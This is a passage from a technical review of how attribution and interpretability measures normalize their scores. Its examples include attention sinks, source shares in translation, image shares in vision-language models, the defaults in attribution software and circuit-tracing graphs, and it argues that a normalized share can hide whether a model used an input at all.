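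Interventions confirmed the difference between idle and broadcast sinks. Setting an idle sink's value to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image, while giving it an ordinary token's value was disruptive. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero changed the representation substantially. Su and colleagues' survey defines sinks partly by their lack of information, which does not fit broadcast sinks.

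The term "broadcast" may overstate what these sinks convey. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcast sink's value with the value from a different image, the representation changed far less than when they inserted an ordinary token's value. In the heads they tested, the sink seems to add much the same vector whatever the image shows, like the constant in model B, which raises the output without depending on the words. A large weight on a token with a large value can therefore carry almost nothing specific to the input, and detecting this requires swapping values between inputs.

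Removing idle sinks can also create broadcast sinks. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained, adding Qiu and colleagues' gate reduced idle sinks from 0.25 per image to none but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Fesser and colleagues' evidence from large trained models is all from vision, so it remains unclear how common broadcast sinks are in language models.

### Adding the value vectors

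Doubts about attention weights predate the research on sinks. In 2019, Sarah Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention Is Not Explanation* that the weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based importance scores, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that these alternative weights were constructed for single examples rather than learned by a model, and that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Both sides mostly studied recurrent networks with one attention layer, so the dispute did not settle how to interpret the many heads of a transformer.

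A more practical response was to include the value vectors. In 2020, Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring token j's contribution to position i by the norm of the vector it actually adds:

nᵢⱼ = ‖ Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ) ‖

Here αʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight in head h, and fʰ(xⱼ) is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. An idle sink now gets a small score and a broadcast sink a large one. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) combined each of several such measures across layers, then compared the results with gradient × input on BERT. The table shows the average rank correlations for three classification tasks.

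| Measure | Movie reviews (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms as shares, residual fixed at one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The improvement over raw attention weights is large on all three tasks, although agreement with gradient × input does not prove that a measure is right, because gradient × input has itself failed several tests.

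The residual in the table is the token's own vector, which a transformer carries past the attention step and adds to the heads' output. To turn norms into shares, as in the third row, Modarressi and colleagues divided each norm by the total for its position and then gave the residual a fixed weight of one half, following an earlier method for attention weights. Suppose two heads each have a sink with a value of exactly zero. The other two tokens contribute 0.3 and 0.2 in the first head, and 0.003 and 0.002 in the second. The shares are 60% and 40% in both heads, and the fixed weight of one half gives each head's output the same importance as the token's own vector.

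Renormalizing therefore brings the problem back. If the sinks' values had norms of 0.01, the sink's share would be about 2% in the first head but 67% in the second, where its weight is close to 1. A reader would again see a dominant sink, this time because everything else was even smaller.

The fourth row of the table keeps the actual sizes, and the correlation on movie reviews rises from 0.48 to 0.73. The treatment of the other components also matters. Adding only the first of the layer's two normalization steps lowered the correlation to −0.21, while GlobEnc, which includes both, raised it to 0.77. Kobayashi and colleagues' mixing ratio also keeps the comparison with the residual. It divides the norm of the other tokens' combined contribution by the sum of that norm and the norm of the token's own part. If the token's own part has a norm of 20 and the two contributions point in the same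 direction, the ratio is 2.4% for the first head and 0.025% for the second.

Even this ratio describes only the vector at one position in one layer. A head could add a large vector that later layers never use, or a small one that changes which of two nearly tied answers the model gives, so the norm alone doesn't show how much the model's output would change without that vector.

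## Measured shares of source text and images, checked by withholding them

Researchers have also measured shares for whole groups of inputs, such as the source sentence in translation or the image that comes with a question. These shares are easier to check than the share of a single word or attention head, because researchers can remove the whole group, run the model again and see how its answers change.

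### The source's share of each translated word

The translation study by Voita and colleagues is the best case for shares. The credit for each translated word can go to the source sentence or to the prefix, and the researchers changed the conditions in ways that should move it from one to the other. They used a version of LRP that counts only positive contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ⁺ / (bⱼ⁺ + Σ zₖⱼ⁺)

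The raised plus sign means negative numbers count as zero, bⱼ is the bias of neuron j, and the sum runs over all neurons k that feed neuron j. Because Voita and colleagues set the total for each prediction to one, the prefix gains whatever share the source loses.

They trained a base-size transformer on 1 million English–French sentence pairs from WMT14, a public translation dataset, and averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. When they replaced the correct French prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at every position, even if the new prefix was only one token long. They interpret this as the start of a hallucination, meaning a translation that has little to do with the source.

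Two other comparisons also matched expectations. Minimum risk training, which trains a model on complete translations it generates itself, reduced hallucinations in earlier work by Wang and Sennrich. The model trained this way had the highest source share of all the models compared when given unrelated prefixes. Source shares were also generally higher in models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs.

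A share's absolute level is less reliable than these differences. The first word has no prefix, so the source's share is 1 by definition. A model that began every translation with "Le" would have the same source share for that word as a model that used the source to choose it.

Counting only positive contributions can also distort the result. Suppose a neuron receives 3 and −2.9 from two source tokens and 1 from the prefix. The source's net contribution is 0.1, a tenth of the prefix's, but the rule gives the source 75% of the relevance. Voita and colleagues tried giving negative contributions equal weight but rejected this because the resulting maps did not look reasonable, which is a rather weak basis for the choice.

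The method also divides constants equally, including the default weight that softmax gives to every position. The source can therefore get credit for attention that any other source sentence of the same length would have received.

These flaws affect correct and unrelated prefixes roughly alike, so they are unlikely to explain a large drop by themselves. But because the shares must add up to a fixed total, the source's share can fall for two reasons. Suppose the source's raw total is 3 and the prefix's is 1, which gives the source 75%. The source's share falls to 25% if its own total drops to 0.33, or if its total stays at 3 and the prefix's rises to 9. In the second case, the model uses the source as much as before. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by publishing the raw totals, or by swapping in a different source sentence under each kind of prefix and measuring how much the output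 changes.

Ma and colleagues had come closer to a withheld-source test in 2018. They trained a translation model with a second decoder that could not see the source, and measured how much its predictions differed from the normal decoder's. Voita and colleagues object that similar predictions from the two decoders would not show that the main model ignores the source. The same objection applies to a chest X-ray result described below.

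### Hallucinations with a normal source share

A random prefix forces a model to continue from words it would not have generated, so Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) studied hallucinations that occur without one in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They took 50,000 English sentences and misspelled some words, capitalized some, or inserted a random token at the start. In 2,200 cases, this small change turned a decent Chinese translation into one that had almost nothing in common with the original translation.

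The source's share was slightly higher in these translations, by about 0.1, when it should have been lower if hallucination meant neglecting the source. Xu and colleagues also tested whether hallucinating models rely heavily on the token that marks the end of the source. That token accounted for 10.8% of the source's contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in the original translations.

The pattern of credit within the source did differ. In hallucinations, the credit was concentrated on fewer source tokens, often at the beginning, and stayed on the same tokens from one output word to the next. In a good translation, it moves through the source. Xu and colleagues measured how much the credit stayed in place using the cosine similarity between the source scores at neighboring steps. This similarity was 3.2 standard deviations higher than in the original translations for hallucinations that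 repeated themselves, and 2.2 higher for the other hallucinations.

They built a small classifier from these patterns and tested it on translations of unaltered sentences. Bilingual annotators had labeled these translations. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a random hallucination above a random translation that isn't one.

| Method | German to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
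| Patterns in LRP scores | 91% | 97% |
| The same without the similarity between steps | 77% | 80% |
| The same patterns in attention weights | 70% | 69% |
| COMET-QE, a model that estimates translation quality | 82% | 89% |

LRP was very useful here, but the classifier hardly uses the source's overall share, which LRP had seemed best suited to measure. One set of the classifier's inputs divides each source token's score by the source's total, which removes the share, and cosine similarity ignores the size of the scores it compares.

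The result makes sense because a misspelling in the source triggered these hallucinations. The output therefore depended on the source, though not on its meaning, and removing the source would probably have changed the output a great deal.

Hallucinations made up 27% and 45% of the translations in the test sets, far more than in normal use. On 10,000 ordinary news sentences, only 45% of the 20 translations the classifier rated most suspicious were hallucinations. Keeping only translations that a sentence-similarity model also flagged raised precision to 89%, but the combined method found only nine.

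Other work has found the source's share more useful. In 2022, David Dale, Elena Voita and colleagues computed it with a different attribution method and reported that using a low share as the signal doubled the detection accuracy for the most severe hallucinations. Using an outside model to measure the similarity between the source and the translation worked even better. The two findings are compatible if the model ignores the source in some hallucinations and responds to it wrongly in others. In that case, a low source share is a reasonable warning sign of hallucination, but a normal share is only weak evidence against it.

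### What a visual share of 50% leaves open

Vision-language models take an image and a text together, and a common worry is that they answer from the text alone. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, measure this with Shapley values. They compute a value φ for every text token and every patch of the image, add up the absolute values for each, and divide:

text share = Σ_text |φⱼ| / (Σ_text |φⱼ| + Σ_image |φⱼ|)

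The image's share is the rest. The shares are computed from absolute values because the aim is to detect any effect a token has, regardless of its direction.

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) later applied the measure to models that generate text. The table combines results from both studies. VQA is a set of questions about photographs. VALSE tests whether a model can tell a correct caption from one with a single altered phrase, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

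| Model | Test | Text share | Image share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | VALSE | 50.7% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| LXMERT | VALSE | 41.9% | 58.1% | 59.6% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned on VQA | VALSE | 62.4% | 37.6% | 50.7% |
| LXMERT | VQA | 51.5% | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned on VQA | VQA | 66.7% | 33.3% | 76.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | VQA | 85% | 15% | 86% |
| BakLLaVA | VQA | 87% | 13% | 72% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | VQA | 89% | 11% | 61% |
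| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | VQA | 97% | 3% | 39% |

CLIP's 49.3% alone doesn't establish that the image matters about as much as the text, as four invented models show. Each has a logit of 4 for its answer, and for simplicity the image and the question each count as a single part.

| Model | Neither | Image only | Question only | Both | Image share | Fall without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
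| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| Adds them up | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Needs only one | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| Barely uses either | 3.996 | 3.998 | 3.998 | 4 | 50% | 0.002 |

The last model is the familiar case in which normalization hides a tiny total. Its raw scores would reveal this, since they add up to 0.004. But the other three models all have the same raw scores, 2 for the image and 2 for the question. A Shapley value averages a part's contribution over the orders in which the parts can be added. That average is the same whether the image is indispensable or redundant, so only withholding the image can distinguish these models.

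ALBEF is a real example of a share that looks informative but isn't. After fine-tuning on VQA, the model judged every pair in VALSE to be a mismatch, whether the caption was right or wrong, yet its image share was 37.6%. The image may have moved the underlying probability without changing the verdict, but the model's scores ranked the correct caption above the altered one only about half the time. Parcalabescu and Frank count it as an advantage that their measure works even when a model fails the task, but this is a drawback for someone who wants to detect whether a model ignored its inputs.

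Errors in the estimates also affect the shares. Because the researchers choose the patches so that text and image have similar numbers of parts, noise alone in the summed absolute scores would produce a share near 50%.

For models that generate several tokens, the 2024 study adds another normalization. It divides the scores for each output token by the sum of their absolute values, then averages over the output tokens. A word that hardly depended on any of the inputs therefore counts as much as one that depended on them heavily. Suppose the first word of an answer has a score of 3 from the image and 1 from the text, and the second has 0.001 from the image and 0.009 from the text. The image's shares are 75% and 10%, which average 42.5%. Adding up the raw scores first would give the image about 75%.

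Parcalabescu and Frank have good reasons not to rely on accuracy instead. A model can use an image and still answer incorrectly, so measuring the drop in accuracy may miss that use. And if a caption doesn't match its image, a model that answers "mismatch" will probably give the same answer without the image. Both objections apply only to scoring by accuracy. A withheld-image test can compare the probabilities of the answers, which may change even if the answer stays wrong or stays the same.

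### Answering without the image

Several studies from 2026 withheld images from newer models, with very different results.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models the questions from six benchmarks without the images and without mentioning that anything was missing. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, all since overtaken by stronger ones. On average, they kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

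These percentages include lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test such as VQA-RAD, a model with 80% accuracy would keep 62.5% of that accuracy by guessing at random. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71%. Guessing among five options would score 20%, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the share kept to 57%. This is still a large share, but it varies between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% with images and 32.1% without, so it kept less than half even before correcting for guesses.

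Asadi and colleagues took a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images and fine-tuned it on the training questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat every frontier vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must therefore contain strong clues to the answers, so a model could do well on the benchmark without X-rays. But for the reason Voita and colleagues gave about the second decoder, we can't conclude that the other models ignored the X-rays.

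Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, found almost no such clues in their questions. They reduced 960 questions from ten benchmarks to two options each and tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Accuracy was 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The weakest model scored hardly better with images than others did without them. When they removed most of the image instead of all of it, by cutting Qwen2.5-7B's image tokens from 1,280 to 16, the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 76%.

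*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) shows an even clearer drop in accuracy when images are withheld. It uses 540 images with their original questions, plus four new questions per image written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, some from the original question and some from the image alone. Six smaller open-weight models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the image but only 5–9% without it. Across all question types, accuracy without the image was 1–9%.

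| Study | Models and questions | With the image | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5.1, microscopy | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| Asadi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, microscopy | 68.8% | 32.1% |
| Kang and colleagues | 20 models, two options | 57–94% | 49–60% |
| Singla and colleagues | Six open-weight models, original questions | 40–69% | 5–9% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the question format. Accuracy below 10% suggests that most of Singla and colleagues' questions had no list of options to guess from. Some also comes from the subject, because a model with medical knowledge can often infer a diagnosis from a description of the patient. Singla and colleagues also tested only the smaller models without images, and these probably know less and are worse at using clues in the wording.

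When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on three benchmarks than when they didn't mention the missing image. Researchers who ask the model to guess in order to find questions that need no image will therefore miss some of them.

None of these tests alone shows that a model ignores an image it is given. A model that keeps all of its accuracy without images may never use them, or it may use them when they are present and rely on the text when they are missing, like the invented model that needs only one of its inputs. Replacing the image with one that makes a different answer correct would help distinguish these cases, because a model that ignores images will keep its old answer.

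### Cutting off the image partway through an answer

The timing of the removal also matters. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) let the model process the image normally, then blocked all attention from the answer to the image. They kept everything the model had already computed, and could start the block at any token of the answer. The loss in accuracy is the accuracy without the block minus the accuracy with it.

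In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-32B counted objects of a given color in artificial scenes. When it answered directly, blocking the answer's access to the image did not reduce accuracy, but blocking the question's access did, so the model seems to have taken the relevant information from the image while processing the question. When it reasoned step by step, blocking the image from the start of the answer reduced accuracy. Blocking it after 32 tokens reduced accuracy about two thirds as much, and blocking it after 64 tokens had little effect. Counting objects in photographs gave a similar result, except that blocking the image after 32 tokens already had little effect.

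The image becomes less important because its content is now in the text. When Osaka and colleagues supplied a written list of all the objects with their colors, blocking the image no longer caused any loss. A list without the colors did not have this effect. They also replaced the stored image information with that of another scene. This moved the model's answers toward the number of objects in the other scene, but the effect was smaller after the model had written down the relevant colors.

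The block shifts the image's attention weight onto the text tokens, because the weights must still sum to one. This disturbance is probably harmless, since the same shift caused no loss when a complete list was present.

Suppose a model answering a question about an image has written "two of the circles are green" and is about to give its answer. An attribution for the answer will give much of the credit to this sentence and little to the image, even though the model based the sentence on the image. Similarly, in translation, the source's share shrinks as the translation grows, but the model wrote the earlier words from the source, so some of their credit belongs indirectly to the source. Shares for a single token cannot measure this indirect contribution, which would require withholding the source from the beginning and having the model write the whole translation again.

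Osaka and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a loss of zero, because other routes through the network may compensate for the blocked one, and individual answers can change in both directions without affecting the average.

### Shares and withheld images on the same model

The 2026 studies that withheld images mostly used different models from those with published image shares, and the questions differ too, so the two sets of results can be compared only indirectly. A direct test would compute the image's share for every question, withhold the image from the same model, and check whether a low share predicts a small change. No published study seems to have done this.

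The closest available check is a set of averages for LXMERT in the first study by Parcalabescu and Frank. On VQA, the image's share was 48.5%. Accuracy was 72.5% with both inputs, 31% without the image and 8% without the question. The image clearly matters, which fits its large share. Removing the question lowered accuracy further, as one would expect when the model has no question to answer. Parcalabescu and Frank remark that such a comparison reveals more about the task than about the model. Because these are averages, they also do not show whether the questions with a low image share are the ones LXMERT can answer without the image.

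A result in the 2024 study by Parcalabescu and Frank allows a rough check on newer models. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral chose the right one of two captions for a photograph in all 100 cases, with an image share of only 4%. If the wrong caption belonged to another photograph, as in the earlier study, the text contained no clue to the right choice, and without the image the model would have guessed correctly only about 50% of the time. In that case, the image decided every answer despite its 4% share.

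The reason may be that the scores explain the probability of the answer token, such as "A". The text contains the instruction to answer with a letter, so the model would hardly ever produce "A" without it. Suppose the probability of "A" is 0 without the text, 0.5 with the text alone and 1 with both. The text adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.75. The image adds nothing if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The image's share is therefore 25%, although only the image favors "A" over "B". If the scores instead explain the difference between the logits of "A" and "B", the text alone contributes nothing, and the image's share rises to 50%. The image's share of the probability could easily fall below 25% if there are many instruction tokens and the absolute value of each token's score is counted separately.

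This is a serious problem for using a low image share as a sign that a model ignored its images. A share of 3% or 4% is as low as one could expect from a model that ignores images, but here it occurred in a model that apparently could not have answered without them.

### A result that depends on the normalization

Normalization can also affect a conclusion about which part of an image matters. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* uses attributions to predict where people look. In a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide, people looked at a picture of a boy, a cake and some toys while they listened to a sentence. After "the boy will eat", they looked at the cake before hearing the word "cake", but they had no such preference after "the boy will move".

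The study uses CLIP's attributions for the words so far to compare the object named at the end of the sentence with the average of the other objects. Before that object was named, its advantage was larger after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move" in all four versions of CLIP, by 0.23 to 0.32 on normalized scores.

These numbers depend heavily on how one treats negative scores. Take invented scores of 0.3 for the cake and 0.1, 0.1 and −0.4 for three other objects:

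| Normalization | Cake | Average of the others | Cake's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative scores to zero, then divide by the total | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Take absolute values, then divide by the total | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Keep the signs and divide by the signed total | 3.00 | −0.67 | 3.67 |

The study uses the first option because it worked best. With only 18 pictures, choosing the normalization by its results makes a positive finding more likely, so the reported p-values of 0.002 to 0.011 are probably too low. Fixing the choice in advance and repeating the analysis on new pictures would show whether the finding holds.

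Shares suit the question, however. A person looking at the picture has to look somewhere, so gaze data are also proportions, and scores that add up to one are a sensible way to predict them. We would need the raw total to find out whether the sentence matched the picture at all.

### When a low share reveals neglect

In the translation experiments, the source's share could fall because the prefix was there to take the credit. This is the main condition for a share to reveal neglect. If S is the raw total of the source and P that of the prefix, both counted as positive, then

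source share = S / (S + P)

Suppose S is 3 and P is 1 at first, and the source then loses most of its influence. What happens to its share depends entirely on the prefix:

| Influence the source has left | Prefix keeps its influence | Prefix loses as much as the source | No prefix yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 10% | 23% | 75% | 100% |
| 1% | 3% | 75% | 100% |

The second column describes a translation model that continues its own text and stops using the source. It also covers a model that answers "two" to every question beginning with "How many", because that model depends on the words of the question, which receive the attribution instead of the image. In both cases, a low share for the source or image can be used to detect that the model ignored it, provided that the method gives inputs with no effect a score near zero.

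The third column describes prior-driven outputs. If a model answers "yes" whatever the image and question are, neither input explains the answer, and the shares only divide up the little influence the inputs have. ALBEF's unchanging answer on VALSE is close to this case. Including the constant part of the output, f(∅), in the total would help, because the credit could then go to it, as it goes to the prefix in the second column. MM-SHAP leaves this term out, although Shapley values provide it.

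## Normalization in attribution software and circuit tracing

Most people who use attribution read whatever their software displays by default rather than choosing a normalization themselves. Newer methods for tracing a model's internal steps also normalize at points that are easy to overlook.

### Inseq's default settings

In *Inseq* (2023), Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues present a Python library that computes attribution scores for the tokens a language or translation model conditions on. It takes most of its methods from Captum, a general attribution library. Inseq combines the scores for the coordinates of each token's embedding into one score per token, an aggregation step that Sarti and colleagues call "fundamental but often overlooked".

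In Inseq's source code, the aggregating function also normalizes the scores unless the user turns off its "normalize" setting. If the user requests scores for both the source sentence and the text generated so far (the prefix), Inseq normalizes them together, so the source's share can fall as the prefix's share rises, as in the translation experiments of Voita and colleagues. If the user requests only source scores, Inseq normalizes them alone, and their total stays the same even if the model ignored the source. Sarti and colleagues recommend including the prefix in most cases.

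Inseq does the division in a helper function, and the result for zero scores depends on how that function guards against dividing by zero. The usual guard in PyTorch, the machine-learning framework Inseq is built on, is to divide by the norm of the scores or by 10⁻¹², whichever is larger, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.normalize* page. With this guard, scores that are all zero stay zero. But model B's scores would still come out the same as model A's, because the guard only makes a difference for scores around a trillionth or smaller.

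Some of Inseq's *aggregation functions* lose information even before this division. One takes the vector norm of a token's coordinate scores, which drops their signs. A token with coordinate scores of 0.3 and −0.3 has a sum of 0 but a norm of 0.42. Sarti and colleagues used this norm in a study of gender bias in translation. They took enough integration steps to bring the Integrated Gradients scores within 0.05 of their required total, but this check doesn't apply to the token scores, because norms have no required total.

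Inseq can also print the probability of each generated token below its scores. In one example, a model translates "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch and renders "her" as "zijn", meaning "his". The table gives "her" a score of 0.21 and "zijn" a probability of 0.65. It does not show how probable "zijn" would have been without the English sentence. Inseq has no built-in row for that probability, although users can add their own.

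### TokenSHAP's last step

TokenSHAP, one of the methods in the password test, works with models that users can only query. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, describe the following procedure:

1. Run the full prompt and save the response.
2. Run the prompt again with each token left out in turn, and with a random sample of other combinations of tokens.
3. Measure how similar each new response is to the saved one, based on the words they share.
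4. Score each token by the average similarity of the runs that include it minus the average similarity of the runs that leave it out.
5. Normalize the scores and return them.

The algorithm gives no formula for the last step. If a model gives the same response to every version of the prompt, all similarities are 1 and all scores are 0. The scores then can't be divided by their total, so the programmer has to decide what to return.

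A public adaptation of TokenSHAP for financial news shows what one such decision looks like. It subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides by the range, so the results run from 0 to 1. If all scores are equal, it returns 0.5 for every token. Applied to the scores of the three-word reviews, this gives:

| Scores before the last step | Scores returned |
|---|---|
| Model A: 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
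| Model B: 0.0024, 0.0012, 0.0004 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| Model C: 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| No effect at all: 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

Stretching the range is worse than dividing by the total in one respect, because it gives a score of 0 to a word that mattered, such as A's third word. Another weakness of the adaptation is that the program fills in nearly equal probabilities for "positive", "negative" and "neutral" when a run fails. If the model ignores the text but one run fails, the failure produces the only difference between the scores, and the last step stretches this difference to the full range.

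In the setting that needs the fewest model runs, TokenSHAP leaves out only one token at a time and loses the size of the effects before normalization. Suppose that leaving out each of three tokens in turn gives similarities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. The first token then scores (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 − 0.4 = 0.45, and the others score −0.30 and −0.15. The scores always sum to zero in this setting because each token is compared only with the others. If leaving out any one of the tokens lowered the similarity to 0.4, all three would score 0, even though each changes the response a great deal.

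Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions for language models. A good method should give the inserted words less importance than the original ones.

| Method | Mean importance of original words minus inserted words |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.017 |
| Asking Llama 3 which words matter | 0.019 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 |

Horovicz and Goldshmidt conclude that TokenSHAP "significantly excelled", which seems too strong. Random scores should show no difference on average, so the 0.017 difference they did show suggests that chance can produce about half of TokenSHAP's result. Horovicz and Goldshmidt give no sample size or confidence interval with these figures. The test also checks which words matter most, so it could not reveal that a prompt as a whole hardly mattered.

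### Plots that include the baseline output

SHAP's text plots show information that the other two tools leave out. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* explains why a language model continues "I know many people who are Russian." with "They love their vodka!". For the word "They", the plot marks a base value of −8.248 and an output of −8.785 on the same axis, and it labels the input tokens with their raw, signed scores. A reader can check that the scores add up to the difference, about −0.54. The score for "Russian", −0.488, is the largest and accounts for nearly all of that total. The absolute values of the scores add up to 1.82, so several effects cancel, as in model D.

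According to a copy of the plotting code on Hugging Face, SHAP scales the colors in the same plot by the largest absolute score in the sample, so readers need the numbers to tell whether that score is tiny.

| Tool | Scores the user sees | Output on the real input | Output on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseq | normalized by default | probability, if requested | no built-in option |
| TokenSHAP adaptation | stretched to run from 0 to 1 | not in the plot | not in the plot |
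| SHAP text plot | raw, with scaled colors | yes | yes |

The word "normalize" can also mean subtraction rather than division. In *plot sentiment analysis*, an example from shapiq, another Shapley library, the "normalize" option subtracts the baseline output from the model's sentiment score so that a fully masked sentence scores 0. This keeps the size of every effect.

### How attribution graphs measure influence

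Attribution graphs extend attribution to the steps inside a model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which was developed at Anthropic. A transformer alternates attention with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to imitate the MLPs with "features", internal units that are mostly inactive and often have a recognizable meaning, such as "the word Digital" or "say a capital". For one prompt, they then draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the imitation gets wrong.

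An edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting them. Edges are raw and signed, and the edges into a feature add up to its input before its activation threshold applies. At this stage, the graph still preserves the size of every direct effect.

The size gets lost when Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output, which they use to decide which nodes to show:

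1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value. (Setting negative weights to zero is an alternative.)
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to one.
3. Multiply the edges along every path from a node to the output, and add up the results over all paths.

If A is the matrix of normalized edges, the third step is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers direct connections, A² covers paths with two steps, and so on. With several possible next tokens, the method weights each by its probability. By default, it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes.

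Only input tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so tracing back from an output always ends at one of these. Their combined influence on the output is always 100%, however little the prompt changed the output. To avoid dividing by zero, the published pseudocode replaces any node's input total below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸. A node with no input therefore passes no influence back, but a node with an input total of 0.0001 still passes back all of its influence.

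The graph has no node for constants, and the formulas in Ameisen and colleagues' paper contain no bias terms, so a constant in an MLP's output must appear either in features that are active on almost every prompt or in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues mention "boring" features that carry little information about a particular prompt, such as one for "this is a math problem", and suggest finding them by comparing related prompts.

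Other researchers have adopted the method with its default thresholds. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* uses 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. It can also save the raw graph, so users can look up the original edge weights. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same two thresholds to image-generating diffusion models but never prunes error nodes.

### A feature with inputs of +3.0 and −2.9

Suppose feature T receives +3.0 from feature P and −2.9 from feature N. T's activation is 0.1, just above its threshold, and T adds 0.1 to the logit of the answer. Other features add 9.9, so the logit is 10.

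T has 1% of the influence on the logit. P supplies 3.0 / 5.9, or 50.8%, of T's input, and N supplies the other 49.2%. P's influence through T is therefore 0.51%, and N's is 0.49%. Both look negligible, which seems right at first because T contributes very little.

But if N were inactive, T's activation would rise to 3.0 and the logit to 12.9. If P were inactive, T would switch off and the logit would fall only to 9.9. N has 29 times P's effect on the logit but slightly less influence, and pruning would probably remove both. Setting negative weights to zero in the first step would give N no influence.

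Dividing T's inputs by their total does not by itself exaggerate T's importance, because T's outgoing edge is proportional to its activation and so remains small. The logit has no outgoing edge, so dividing its inputs by their total loses their overall size. If all the edges into the logit were a thousand times smaller, every influence score would stay the same.

### What the graphs leave out

Attribution can't be traced back past an error node, because error nodes have no incoming edges. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refuses a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal.

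They also freeze attention, so the graph takes the attention weights as given and shows what information moved between positions but not why. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options without showing how the model knew that 1945 was correct. In another example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word works mainly by directing attention, so they don't take its low influence to mean that the model ignored it.

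The graph also omits inactive features by default. When a question names someone the model knows, features for the familiar name suppress other features that would make the model decline to answer. The graph therefore leaves out one of the name's most important effects. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

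Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that leads back to input tokens instead of error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient and measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' main method had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 when each layer had its own imitation. Both scores use the normalized edges, so a replacement score of 0.61 does not mean that the prompt accounts for 61% of the logit.

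### How well influence predicts the effect of removing a feature

Influence is only an estimate, which Ameisen and colleagues tested by intervening in the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Influence predicted these changes better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. They also found a rank correlation of 0.72 between each feature's influence on later features and the relative change in those features' activations.

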